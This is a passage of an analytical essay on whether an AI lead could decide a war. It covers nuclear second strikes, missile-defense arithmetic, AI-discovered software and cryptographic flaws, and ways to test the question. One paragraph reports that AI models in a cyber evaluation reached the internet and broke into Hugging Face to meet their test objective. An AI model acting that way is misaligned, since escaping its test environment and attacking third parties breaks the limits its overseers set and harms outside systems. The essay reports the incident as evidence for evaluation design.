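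Decoy trucks work against most of these sensors, though each needs a driver and has to behave like a real launcher. Attackers can use decoys too. If the defender's crews hide whenever a radar satellite passes, the attacker can launch cheap dummy satellites to make the crews hide more often.

In a crisis, the defender could shoot down or disable satellites and move its launchers through the resulting gaps in coverage. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official who joined Winter-Levy in the 80,000 Hours interview, called this a provocative step that would be less likely in peacetime. Disabling a constellation of hundreds of small satellites would also be harder than disabling a few large ones. Such constellations may also help defenders. Fetter and Sankaran expect them to make nuclear communications and early warning harder to destroy.

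### Intercepting what survives

If a few missiles survived the first strike, the leader could still try to shoot them down. The United States has 44 interceptors for defending its territory against long-range missiles, and Pimpale gives each a 55 percent chance of hitting its target. If the shots are independent, the chance that four interceptors all miss the same object is

0.45^4 = 0.041, or about 4 percent

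At four shots per object, 44 interceptors can engage 11 objects. If all 11 were real warheads, there would be a 37 percent chance that at least one got through. If each warhead traveled with four convincing decoys, the defender would have to shoot at five objects to stop one warhead. It could then engage only two warheads and their decoys, while a single surviving submarine could launch dozens of warheads.

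The calculation also assumes that misses are unrelated. If all the interceptors had the same sensor fault, or the same decoy fooled them all, firing four would be little better than firing one.

Decoys work best in the middle of a missile's flight, when it is in space. Space has almost no air to slow a light balloon, so the balloon travels along with the heavy warhead. The atmosphere separates them later, but Pimpale says the defender then has less than 30 seconds to act. The defender can avoid the problem by hitting the missile soon after launch, before it releases the warhead or decoys, but the interceptor must already be close by.

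Winter-Levy thinks the contest between missiles and missile defenses strongly favors the side launching the missiles, and recommends a paper on the subject by the physicist Laura Grego. The attacker can fire many missiles together, attack from an unexpected direction, strike the defenses first or use hypersonic weapons, which maneuver in flight. AI could help the defender tell warheads from decoys, but it would need reliable data on the decoys, which Winter-Levy expects rivals to hide or falsify during their missile tests.

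Some of these countermeasures weaken the retaliation. Russia's Sarmat missile can carry 16 ordinary warheads but only three hypersonic gliders, according to Pimpale.

A country could also avoid missile defenses. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, and a government might smuggle a small nuclear device into its enemy's territory. Pimpale considers Poseidon a minor threat because it can attack only coastal targets, where sonar could detect it and ordinary torpedoes could stop it. This argument does not apply to a smuggled bomb, which might be in place before the war began.

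### What Israel's interception rates show

Aschenbrenner cites Israel's defense against Iran's attack in April 2024. Israel said it and its allies stopped 99 percent of more than 300 drones and missiles, but more than half were slow drones, and the defenders had time to prepare. Iran relied more on ballistic missiles in later attacks, and a larger share got through. In October 2024 it fired nearly 200, and more than 20 hit an Israeli air base. During the 12-day war of June 2025 it fired more than 500, and Israel put its interception rate at 80 to 90 percent.

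Those rates can be good enough against conventional warheads, but a defense against nuclear warheads needs much higher ones. If a submarine launched 200 nuclear warheads, a 99 percent interception rate would let two through, and an 85 percent rate would let 30 through. Intercontinental missiles also travel faster than the ones Iran used and can carry several warheads each. Israel's record shows that missile defense can save many lives, but it is poor evidence that a state could safely start a nuclear war.

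### Golden Dome and cheap interceptors

Pimpale doesn't think present defenses are adequate either, but he argues that AI could make interceptors cheap enough to deploy in huge numbers. An American ground-based interceptor cost about $70 million in 2011, and he expects AI to bring this down to about $3 million. Each interceptor could carry many small kill vehicles, devices that destroy a warhead by steering into it.

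He believes such a system could probably stop 20 missiles with 16 warheads each, or 320 warheads. At the present 55 percent success rate, the leader would need eight shots per warhead to bring the expected number of warheads that get through below one. That would take 2,560 kill vehicles, or 128 interceptors if each carried 20. At $3 million per interceptor, the total would be only $384 million.

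If each warhead came with four convincing decoys, the leader would need 640 interceptors costing $1.9 billion, which a superpower could still easily afford. Pimpale puts the present cost of a silo at $21 million, so giving each interceptor its own would add about $13 billion. On these assumptions, a few decoys per warhead, which easily defeat 44 single interceptors, would no longer defeat the defense.

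The follower could add more decoys, though. Each would force the leader to buy eight more kill vehicles, at a cost of $1.2 million, so adding a decoy would still be worthwhile if it cost less than that to build and launch. Pimpale's answer to decoys is a laser in space that fires a brief pulse at each object. The pulse vaporizes a little of the surface, which pushes a light decoy slightly off course but hardly moves a heavy warhead. The interceptors can then ignore the decoys.

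Golden Dome, the missile defense program of the second Trump administration, has revived the idea of putting interceptors in orbit, where they could hit missiles soon after launch. At any given moment, most would be over the wrong part of the world. Pimpale assumes the leader would need 10,000 interceptors in orbit to stop one missile, and 100,000 to stop ten fired in quick succession from a submarine. A submarine with 16 missiles might therefore get six past even the larger constellation, leaving up to 48 warheads for the ground-based interceptors to stop.

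He estimates that 100,000 orbiting interceptors would cost about $20 billion, half to build and half to launch. This assumes $100,000 per interceptor and launch costs of $100 per kilogram. Fetter and Sankaran consider $500 per kilogram possible with SpaceX's Starship rocket. At that launch cost, and at roughly $1 million per interceptor, as in a 1988 estimate for a similar American project, the total would be $150 billion. The leader would also have to replace satellites in low orbits every few years. Even so, a country that spends more than $800 billion a year on defense could afford such a system.

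Winter-Levy quoted a very different figure, about $3.5 trillion over 20 years for a system that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's. The two estimates cover different systems and periods, but much of the gap comes from what Pimpale expects of AI, cheap rockets and mass production.

### Deception

Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, has argued that AI could improve military deception enough to offset its improvements in detection. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Lalwani used this argument to question whether a leader could ever be certain that it had found every weapon. To be certain, it would also have to know that it had seen through every deception.

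Suppose the follower has 100 mobile launchers among 10,000 heavy trucks, and the leader's software correctly identifies 99 percent of the launchers and 99 percent of the ordinary trucks. It would flag 99 launchers, but it would also mistake 99 ordinary trucks for launchers. If better AI raised its accuracy to 99.9 percent, it would flag nearly all the launchers and only about ten ordinary trucks. But if the follower added 500 decoys that matched real launchers in everything the satellites could measure, even the best software would flag those too.

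Geist's argument for decoys is most convincing if both sides have capable AI, because the follower could use its own to test decoys before deploying them. A follower with much weaker AI might build decoys with a small flaw that only the leader's software could detect, and might not find out until the attack. That follower would be safer using methods that don't depend on fooling a particular sensor, such as keeping launchers under a mountain.

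Geist also thinks some of the problems in finding nuclear forces may be computationally intractable even for extremely advanced AI. Winter-Levy was not sure about going that far.

### A surprise attack in peacetime

Pimpale's main reply is that most of these countermeasures are not in use on an ordinary day. Russia and China normally keep their mobile launchers in garrisons at known locations and their bombers at bases, with only a handful of submarines at sea. An attacker that struck without warning would have to find the few submarines on patrol and destroy everything else before the defender could launch, but it would not have to search roads or see into tunnels.

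Speed would help with the second task. According to Pimpale, missiles fired on low paths from submarines near the coast could travel 2,000 kilometers in about ten minutes. He estimates that national leaders would need at least 15 minutes to assess the attack and order retaliation, and interference with command systems could slow them further. Destroying the capital might delay retaliation by another ten minutes, but it would also kill the leaders who could surrender.

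More accurate missiles might make governments more willing to attack, because smaller warheads could destroy the same targets and kill fewer people. Pimpale says a 5-kiloton warhead could destroy a hardened silo with an average miss of about 50 meters, and 0.3 kilotons would be enough with a miss of 10 to 15 meters. He thinks warheads this small could limit deaths to tens of thousands. A 1986 study of larger warheads striking American silos predicted 2 to 15 million deaths from fallout.

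This is the strongest part of Pimpale's case, because a countermeasure gives no protection until it is deployed. But the surprise would have to be almost complete. If four submarines were at sea and the attacker had a 95 percent chance of destroying each, there would be a 19 percent chance that at least one survived. The attacker would therefore want missile defense, which Pimpale says makes the whole plan viable.

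But he expects a large missile defense to take three to five years to build, in plain view. A rival could use that time to send more submarines to sea and move its launchers out of their garrisons, which would remove the easy targets. So the leader would struggle to have both surprise and a large missile defense. Its best hope might be that the rival eventually tires of staying on alert.

The preparations could reveal the plan too. Pimpale thinks an attack would need months of coordination among several branches of the armed forces, and any leak could put the rival on alert. The attacker might also have to disarm its victim's allies. Britain and France, for example, have promised to help defend the United States.

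### What a rival can see

Rivals can see a missile defense being built, but, as Winter-Levy observed, they may not notice when a state gets better at analyzing the intelligence it already collects. He thinks the United States probably already has more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can study. It can also learn what Chinese launchers look like from military parades in Beijing. Better software could search this material for patterns in where the launchers go and greatly reduce the area to attack, without any new satellites. Sanchez expects only one improvement to help find submarines, AI applied to passive sonar, and that could also go largely unnoticed.

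Rivals would have no obvious reason to respond to a breakthrough they couldn't see, so the advantage could last a long time. But it would help only with finding weapons. To intercept weapons that survived its attack, the leading country would still need hardware that its rivals could see. Without that hardware, its software would have to be almost perfect, and its president would have to risk the country's cities on a system that nobody had tested in a real attack.

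The leader could try to disguise the hardware. Pimpale suggests that the United States might secretly adapt Starlink communication satellites to detect radar echoes, and that China could do the same with its Qianfan constellation. He doubts that either could keep the secret for long. Governments also react to systems that have an innocent explanation. When the United States deployed THAAD missile defenses in South Korea to defend against North Korea, China protested that the system might help distinguish Chinese warheads from decoys.

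A follower can guard against breakthroughs it cannot see by keeping more submarines at sea, moving its launchers at random and building decoys. Governments don't always take such precautions, as the Soviet Union's slow response to American tracking of its submarines shows. Precautions also carry risks. Winter-Levy warned that launchers that drive faster are more likely to crash, and that officers who are allowed to fire on their own are more likely to start a nuclear war by mistake.

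## Software and cryptography: when research is most of the cycle

Few weapons fit the proponents' argument as well as software attacks. A leader may need only a program to break into a rival's computers, whereas hunting submarines or shooting down missiles requires a great deal of hardware. Finding a software flaw and writing an attack that uses it are almost entirely cognitive work, and copying the finished attack costs almost nothing. In terms of Amdahl's law, r, the share of the cycle spent on research, is close to 1, so making research 100 times faster could make the attacker's whole cycle nearly 100 times faster.

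AI can also learn this work more easily than most kinds of engineering. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, notes that developers can generate training data from normal computer operations, experiments or AI systems playing against themselves. An AI can practice on a real web browser, but one that designs torpedoes has to rely on a simulated ocean.

### Why patches arrive late

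The defender's cycle has four steps. Someone finds the flaw, programmers write a patch that removes it, testers check that the patch doesn't break anything else, and the owner of every affected machine installs it. AI can speed up the first two steps about as much as it speeds up the attacker's work, and it can help with testing. Installation is often the slowest step because it depends on thousands or millions of owners. Power station operators can't restart their control computers whenever they like, and some owners don't know they are running the software.

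In March 2017 Microsoft released a patch for a Windows flaw that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had reportedly exploited in secret for years. In April hackers published the agency's tool for exploiting it. On 12 May, 59 days after the patch came out, a self-spreading program called WannaCry used the same flaw to infect more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, including many in British hospitals. Both the attackers and the defenders had finished their research by then, but many computer owners had not installed the patch.

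Better AI on both sides may not help the defender, as an invented example shows. Suppose attackers and defenders start together and each need eight weeks to find a certain flaw. Attackers then need four weeks to write an attack, while defenders need one to write a patch and ten to test and install it. The attack is ready after 12 weeks and the patch is in place after 19, so the defenders are exposed for seven weeks. If AI makes the finding and writing 100 times faster for both sides, the attack is ready in less than a day, but the patch still takes just over ten weeks, so the exposure grows to about ten weeks. Defenders can avoid it only by testing and installing patches faster or by starting about ten weeks before the attackers.

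Software makers can also search their products for flaws before release, when fixing them requires no patch to customers' computers. Over time this could favor defenders, though it would help a follower less than a leader, because the follower's weaker AI would miss flaws that the leader's could find. But rival countries run much of the same software, so the follower can install the patches that the leader's companies publish. If the leader instead keeps a flaw secret, it leaves most of its own country's computers exposed.

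### Mythos Preview and the defenders' head start

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model that had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, according to CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*. Anthropic withheld the model from the public and gave selected organizations access through a program called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair important software first.

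*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, by Britain's AI Security Institute, reports significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks. The institute's researchers could not determine whether the model posed a serious threat to well-defended systems, Quinn reported for the technology site Digit.

In *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, a June review of public evidence for the research group Epoch AI, Chauvin, Barry and colleagues (2026) estimated that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend in writing exploits, the programs that turn a flaw into an attack. They could not tell how much better it was at finding flaws, because Project Glasswing had also sharply increased spending on the search for them.

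The search left programmers with a lot of work. By 22 May, the model had flagged an estimated 23,019 flaws in open-source software and rated 6,202 of them as high or critical in severity. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) identifies the bottleneck as people's capacity to sort and report the flaws and to design and deploy patches. The scan covered more than 1,000 projects, according to Build Fast with AI's *Project Glasswing* (2026), and outside security firms confirmed 90.6 percent of the 1,752 findings they checked. The model flagged an average of about six serious flaws per project, but volunteers maintain many of these projects in their spare time, and they have to check every report because some are wrong.

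Some defenders moved quickly. Mozilla fixed 271 of the model's findings in a single version of its Firefox browser, according to Build Fast with AI. But on 8 June the security expert Bruce Schneier observed that developers had patched almost none of the flaws that Project Glasswing had found. He also complained that Anthropic was withholding the details outsiders would need to understand why (Schneier, 2026, *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*). Some of the secrecy was normal. Anthropic explained that, by convention, whoever finds a flaw keeps it private for 90 days, or until about 45 days after a patch if one arrives sooner, and Schneier was writing only 62 days after the announcement.

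Anthropic's lead over its competitors may have been even shorter. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reported that, by mid-May, outside testing suggested OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber was as good as Mythos Preview at finding flaws and writing exploits. That was about five weeks after the announcement, half the time defenders needed in the invented example. However, Chauvin and colleagues rated Mythos Preview well ahead of GPT-5.5 at writing exploits, so its lead in that skill may have lasted longer.

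Defenders mainly need to know when a hostile group will have such a model, not when a competing company will. Restricting access seems to have given defenders several months. Skeptics cited in Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* pointed out that the launch of GPT-5.5 had not led to a catastrophe. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reported that in late August more than 100 companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, still saw a "limited window" to strengthen defenses but expected it to last only months. A few days later, OpenAI said it would at first limit the strongest hacking abilities of its Astra model to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

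The head start therefore helped most where one company could both write a patch and send it to users. A government planning an attack would keep the list of flaws secret, giving its rival no head start. The rival would have to find the flaws with weaker AI or wait until the attack revealed them.

### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

AI has also found weaknesses in the mathematics that protects data. Public-key cryptography lets two computers that have never communicated agree on a secret key and check each other's digital signatures, which prove who sent a message or wrote a program. Its older methods rely on problems such as factoring very large numbers. Ordinary computers have been far too slow to solve them at the sizes in use, but a large quantum computer could.

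In July, Anthropic researchers used the model Mythos Preview to find a much better attack on HAWK, a proposed signature method, and a new way to attack a shortened version of the common cipher AES. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that neither result affected a system in use. The model took about 60 hours on the HAWK work, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES*.

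The next findings did affect systems in use. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) announced that researchers at the two companies, testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had reported the weaknesses to the US government, were withholding their methods, and did not consider the findings an immediate threat to the public. Three days earlier, the NSA had told operators of American national security systems to immediately start speeding up their move to newer cryptography.

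Neither the companies nor the government has named the affected methods. They also have not said whether the weaknesses break those methods or only undermine some of the assumptions behind them (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*). The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda inferred that the problem lies in a widely used family called 256-bit elliptic curves and can be exploited without a quantum computer (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*).

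Replacements already existed. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets American cryptographic standards, had run an open competition from 2016 to 2024 to choose "post-quantum" methods that a quantum computer should not be able to break. The two companies say these methods use different mathematics and do not share the newly discovered weaknesses.

Installing the new methods is taking much longer than finding the weaknesses did. Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for a large share of the world's websites, turned on post-quantum encryption by default in October 2022, according to heise online's *Cloudflare Report*. It took three years to protect most human traffic on the network, a milestone Cloudflare announced in *State of the post-quantum Internet in 2025* (2025). By June 2026 the encryption protected more than two-thirds of browser traffic.

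Browsers are the easy part because they update themselves. According to Cloudflare's *The post-quantum EO is an important milestone* (2026), the change to new signatures has only just begun. Browsers, servers and the authorities that vouch for websites all have to change together, and the new signatures are larger, which can slow some connections. System owners also have to turn off the old methods, or an attacker may be able to force a connection back to a weaker one. Some equipment can't be updated, and the NSA told operators to decide how to deal with it, according to Otto's *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (2026).

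An executive order in June gave American agencies until the end of 2030 to replace quantum-vulnerable encryption in their most sensitive systems, and until the end of 2031 to replace the signatures. In late October, NIST still planned to wait until after 2035 to prohibit the old methods altogether, according to EconoTimes' *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (2026). By early December it was preparing a faster timetable. Anthropic and OpenAI moved their own deadlines from several years away to the first half of 2027, so an organization can move faster if it has enough money, skill and concern about the threat.

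### What preparing in advance can do

Choosing the new standards took eight years. If that work had started in December 2026 and taken as long, installation could not have begun until the end of 2034. AI might have designed replacements sooner, but cryptographers trust a method largely because many people have tried to break it and failed. Starting early saved those years of design and checking, but most of the installation still had to be done.

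Cryptographers had worried about quantum computers since 1994, when the mathematician Peter Shor showed how a quantum computer could factor large numbers. The methods they prepared, which were based on different problems, also helped against AI systems that found weaknesses by doing mathematics, a threat they had not planned for. That supports the advice of Generous and colleagues to prepare many different options.

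Even prepared countermeasures can have flaws. In the same week, Anthropic published a separate result that weakens the mathematics behind two of the new standards. *NIST mulls more ‘aggressive’ timeline on PQC migration* (Johnson, 2026) reports that exploiting it would almost certainly require a quantum computer and enormous computing power, and NIST (2026) said it remained confident in its standards. Dustin Moody, who leads this work at NIST, told Johnson that every round of evaluation had eliminated at least one candidate because of newly discovered flaws. NIST supports several methods partly for that reason. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), thought in July that there could be no better time for AI to become good at breaking ciphers, because the world was already replacing them. His one exception was if AI undermined all the hard problems that cryptographers use.

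In a military rivalry, a country that discovers a weakness in encryption might keep it secret. Suppose the leader finds a practical way to break the follower's encryption, and the follower's AI is seven months behind, as Pimpale estimates China's to be. If the follower discovers the weakness seven months later and then needs four years to replace its equipment, the leader can read its messages for four years and seven months. A short lead in AI can therefore give the leader years of access when replacement is slow, unless the follower had already switched to unaffected methods.

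Replacing encryption late also can't protect messages that the leader has already recorded. The NSA warned that adversaries are collecting encrypted information now to read later. A follower's war plans might still be useful to the leader years after the follower sent them.

The leader would have trouble protecting itself quietly, though. The United States could not urge thousands of its operators and suppliers to hurry without alerting its rivals, who can adopt the same published standards. The two companies also made their discoveries separately, as British and German scientists did with radar-blinding foil, so a leader could not count on being the only one to know.

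### Air gaps, backups and untested attacks

Weisiger considers hacking the most plausible area for AGI to outperform people significantly, but he doubts that AGI hacking could leave an enemy defenseless. Defenders already keep some critical computers disconnected from outside networks, a measure called an air gap, and Weisiger argues that AGI would have no reliable way around it. He adds that cyberattacks have never generally disabled a society, even in Ukraine, where Russia has had every reason to use its full cyber capabilities.

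Attackers have crossed air gaps before. Stuxnet, a program that most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, damaged about 1,000 centrifuges at Iran's Natanz nuclear plant around 2009 and 2010, although their control systems had no internet connection. It probably got in on a USB drive or a contractor's computer. But Iran replaced the centrifuges, and the attackers had to wait for someone to carry the program inside. Superhuman speed would not have shortened that wait. Air gaps also limit defenders, because an air defense network needs data from distant radars to work.

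Backups protect systems that have to stay connected. Suppose an attacker must disable ten command centers and has a 90 percent chance against each. If the centers use different software and the chances are independent, the attacker has only a 35 percent chance of disabling all ten. If all ten run the same program, one flaw may work against every center, and that chance could be as high as 90 percent. A follower that buys identical systems to save money gives up much of the benefit of having ten.

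An attacker can test its program on a copy of the target's software, but it seldom knows exactly how the target has configured it, and it can't fully rehearse the attack on the real system without revealing itself. Routine updates also keep changing the target. If an attack needs five flaws, and updates have a 5 percent chance of closing each one in any month, the chance that all five are still open after a year is 0.95^60, or about 5 percent. A leader with better AI could keep finding replacement flaws, but it would be relying on an attack it had never tried on the actual target.

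Researchers have not settled whether AI will favor attackers or defenders. Lohn collected nine arguments that attackers have the advantage in cyber conflict and nine that defenders do, and considered how AI might change each. For example, attackers need only one success and can choose when to strike, while defenders design the network and can monitor it. Lohn concluded that there was no single answer. Cost-exchange ratios don't help much either, because published estimates of the cost of an offensive operation differ by up to a factor of a million.

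RAND's *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette, 2026) lists cyber offense against cyber defense as one of the four, alongside quantity against quality, hiding against finding, and centralized against decentralized command. It suggests that the US military use AI to support cyber resilience, the ability to keep working during an attack and recover afterward. That is sensible advice for a follower too, because resilience doesn't depend on guessing which flaw the leader has found.

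### Timed disruption and nuclear command

Proponents can reply that disrupting part of a society for a few hours could be enough if the leader's bombers or missiles arrive in that time. About an hour before Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, Russian hackers disabled tens of thousands of modems on Viasat's satellite network, which Ukraine's military used. Viasat shipped tens of thousands of replacements over the following weeks. Russia had timed the attack well, but Ukrainian forces used other ways to communicate, and the Russian columns failed to take Kyiv.

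Timing would matter most in an attack on a nuclear command system, which includes the sensors that warn of an attack and the communications that carry the order to retaliate. In the fast surprise attack that Pimpale describes, hackers would need to delay that order for only the few minutes before warheads hit the silos and garrisons.

Submarines at sea can wait much longer. To eliminate the follower's second-strike capability by hacking alone, the leader would have to block every communication route to every submarine for as long as the crews could stay at sea. Hacking also couldn't change orders written in advance. Each British missile submarine carries a letter from the prime minister, kept in a safe, that tells the commander what to do if an attack has destroyed the government.

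Parts of nuclear command systems are also old and isolated. Until 2019 the US Air Force used eight-inch floppy disks in a system for sending messages to its nuclear forces. Such equipment is hard to reach over the internet but also hard to maintain. Modern replacements add software and connections, which give the side with better AI more places to look for flaws.

Hacking a nuclear command system could also provoke the retaliation it is meant to prevent. A government that discovered an intruder during a crisis might not know whether the intruder was spying or preparing an attack, so it might move its missiles out of their garrisons or let more officers fire on their own authority. The leader would also need the hacking, the strike and the missile defense all to work on the first attempt. If each had an independent 90 percent chance of success, the plan would succeed only 73 percent of the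 time.

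## What evidence could settle the question

Both camps can explain away almost any result unless they say in advance what they expect. Skeptics can count any countermeasure, however late, as evidence that rivals can adapt, and proponents can dismiss it by imagining a more capable AI. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon compares the proponents' habit to Calvinball, a comic-strip game whose players make up the rules as they go. If AGI can do anything the laws of physics allow, he argues, there are infinitely many threats and no way to protect against them.

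Skeptics can also rely on untested ideas. Fearon relays a suggestion that, if the oceans became transparent, missile submarines could move to Lake Superior, Lake Baikal or Lake Qinghai, where enemy submarine hunters could not follow. This may be a good idea, but it should count as a countermeasure only once a navy has deployed submarines in one of these lakes.

### What each side should predict

Fearon makes one of the skeptics' firmest predictions. He doesn't think any AI, even superintelligence, would significantly help a state take large amounts of territory from a nuclear-armed rival. He allows that the first state to exploit AGI might seize marginal territory. He also thinks a one-sided ability to disable an enemy's military computers could greatly strengthen a conventional attack, at least in the short run. His prediction would therefore be wrong if a nuclear power lost a major province,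 but not if it lost only a small island.

In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner predicts that whoever leads on superintelligence "will have a decisive military advantage." He thinks a lead of one to three years could be enough, which makes the claim testable in principle. If a state had superintelligence three years before its rival and still could not overcome the rival's forces, he would be wrong. Tests have to measure what the leader could do, because a leader able to conquer its rival might choose not to, and continued peace would therefore not refute him.

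Some narrower measurements could come much sooner:

| What to measure | Skeptics should expect | Proponents should expect |
|---|---|---|
| Countermeasure lag as the gap in AI widens | Little change | Much longer lags |
| Leader's time from design to fielded hardware | A modest fall, limited by testing and production | A severalfold fall within a few years |
| Leader's weapons with no adequate countermeasure | A number that rises and falls | A number that keeps rising |
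| Cost-exchange ratio of simple countermeasures, such as decoys | Usually favors the follower | Turns against the follower |

The answers may differ from one kind of weapon to another. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps and at different times in different fields, so that neither the United States nor China gains an absolute advantage. He accepts that a single profound threshold could change this. If software attacks behaved as proponents expect and warships as skeptics expect, the two camps would still have to settle whether software alone can decide a war.

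### A dataset of weapons and countermeasures

The six contests in the table of historical lags are too few and too famous to show how long countermeasures usually take. A better dataset would cover hundreds of weapons selected by a rule, such as every new radar, jammer and guided missile that a major army fielded after 1940. For each weapon, historians would record when it first worked, when the enemy learned of it, and when the enemy's troops received a crude countermeasure and then an adequate one. They would also record which stage caused most of the delay and how far apart the two sides were in technology.

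If lags grew sharply as the technology gap widened, that would support the proponents. If production and training caused most of the delay even when the gap was wide, having weaker AI would hurt a follower less than proponents think.

The dataset must also include weapons that nobody countered. Suppose it contains 20 weapons. Defenders countered 12 of them within two years, and the other eight were still working when their wars ended, at least three years after their first use. A historian who left out those eight because they have no lag to record would conclude that defenders counter every weapon within two years, when the correct figure is 60 percent. Medical researchers use survival analysis to handle the same problem with patients who are still alive when a trial ends, and it would also work here.

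Even a perfect record could leave a lot of doubt. If defenders had countered all 30 weapons of some type in time, the true failure rate could still be about 10 percent, because 30 straight successes would happen about 4 percent of the time at that rate. A follower facing ten new weapons would then have a 65 percent chance of failing to counter at least one in time. The record would also include no weapons from a country with AGI.

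### Johnson and coauthors on insurgent attacks

Existing quantitative work measures something slightly different. Johnson, Carran and colleagues (2011), in *Dynamic Red Queen explains patterns in fatal insurgent attacks*, studied how the pace of deadly attacks on coalition troops changed in Afghanistan and Iraq. For each province, they listed the days on which insurgents killed at least one coalition soldier and measured the gaps between those days. They then fitted the formula

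τₙ = τ₁ × n^(−b)

where τ₁ is the first gap, τₙ is the nth gap, and b shows how quickly the gaps shrink. If the first gap is 100 days and b is 0.5, the fourth gap is 50 days and the hundredth is 10. If b is zero the gaps stay the same, and if it is negative they grow.

The provinces' values of b were scattered around 0.5. Provinces with a longer first gap, τ₁, tended to escalate faster, roughly according to b = 0.91 × log₁₀(τ₁) − 1.25. The researchers could therefore estimate the dates of later fatal days from the first gap alone, sometimes years ahead. They report that even their worst predictions had the right order of magnitude. In Iraq, b turned negative around the time of the American troop surge.

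Johnson and colleagues explain the pattern as a race between the insurgents, whom they call the Red Queen, and the coalition, the Blue King. In the simplest version, the insurgents' lead moves up or down one step at random on each fatal day. After n fatal days, the lead is typically about the square root of n. If insurgents kill more often in proportion to their lead, the gaps between fatal days shrink in inverse proportion to the square root of n, so b is 0.5. If the coalition countered every innovation immediately, b would stay near zero, and if it never adapted, b could reach 1 or more. *Quantitative patterns in drone wars* (2014) extends the approach to drone strikes, where the stronger side does the attacking.

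The number b can mislead about which side is adapting faster, though a single measure of this would be very useful in the dispute about AGI. If jammers stopped nine bombs out of ten and insurgents responded by planting ten times as many, soldiers would die just as often and the jammers would seem useless. Part of the relationship between b and the first gap may also be a statistical artifact, because both numbers come from the same fitted curve. A chance error that makes the first gap look longer also makes the later gaps seem to shrink faster.

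The Monkey Cage's *The Red Queen Goes to War* (2011) criticizes the version of the study published in *Science*. The study covered about 440 fatal bomb attacks in Afghanistan, but coalition records showed at least 21,000 bombs that had exploded or been found, so its data included only about 2 percent. The study also left out civilians and did little to test other explanations.

The study still gives skeptics some support, because insurgents with far worse laboratories than the coalition's became deadlier in many provinces for years. But about half the provinces had too few fatal days to analyze, and the coalition may have adapted best in those. The method also can't show how long any countermeasure took or what delayed it.

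### Contests between teams with unequal AI

A small-scale experiment could create the sudden gap in AI that past wars lack. One team would design sensors and the other decoys, using AI models released 6, 12 or 24 months apart. They would then swap models and roles, in case one team was more skilled or one task was easier. Judges would record who won each round and how long each team took to prepare.

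Skeptics should expect the weaker team's results to level off as the gap widens, because a good enough decoy will fool any software. Proponents should expect the weaker team to lose almost every round once the gap is large enough.

The organizers could run each contest both in simulation and with teams that had to order parts and build working equipment. If the team with better AI won 90 percent of the simulated rounds but only 60 percent of the physical ones, the need to build equipment would have erased most of its advantage. The organizers would need about 200 rounds to reliably distinguish a 60 percent win rate from an even match. At one physical round a week, that would take nearly four years. Both AI models would be obsolete long before then, so several contests would have to run at once.

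No public trial in electronic warfare or drone defense seems to have deliberately given the two sides unequal AI. The closest work is on hacking. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, compared AI agents with people in offensive cyber operations. They note that tests against defenders who fight back are much more complex and expensive, and that the results depend on the defenders' skill. But they think such tests are now necessary because AI has become too capable for simpler ones.

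AI agents may also win by ignoring the rules. According to CSIS's *Red Kraken*, OpenAI revealed in July 2026 that models in a cyber evaluation had gotten onto the internet and broken into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, to achieve their test objective. An AI that stole the other team's decoy designs would win without having designed a better sensor. Theft could also win a real war, though, so the organizers would have to decide whether to forbid it.

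Any set of rules also excludes some of the follower's options. A decoy team can't hide its launchers under a mountain, find an ally or bomb the other team's data center. It also has much less to fear from losing than a country does.

### What wargames can show

RAND, a research organization that advises the US government, has run a series of wargames called Infinite Potential about crises involving advanced AI, including a scenario called Cyber Surprise. The players act as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the president's most senior security officials, and recommend a response. RAND's Rich Girven describes the reports on the games as evidence about human reasoning.

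A war game about a surprise cyberattack can show how people make decisions, because the players really do have to decide whom to believe, how long to wait and what to risk. It can't show whether a real AI could carry out the attack, because the designers decide beforehand what the attack can do. If they write a scenario in which a rival's AI has broken into the power grid, the players have to treat that as fact.

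RAND's other games have produced findings of this kind. In Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*, the players' advice depended on how much time they thought they had and how large an advantage they expected the first country with AGI to gain. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*, describe the difficult decisions, missing capabilities and institutional problems revealed by ten games in which 119 participants dealt with the accidental release of an AI-generated virus. Sytsma (2026), in *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios*, uses 26 games to describe what participants believed the country would need during severe economic disruption.

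War games could be most useful for studying the first stage of the weapons cycle, noticing a need. Researchers could show many groups of officials the same ambiguous signs of a new weapon and measure how long each group takes to fund a countermeasure. AI could make it cheaper to repeat such games. In CSIS's exercise on 21 July 2026, members of two congressional committees played against an AI agent representing Beijing. But an AI may not behave as Chinese leaders would, and officials may act differently in a game because they know nobody will die if they are wrong.

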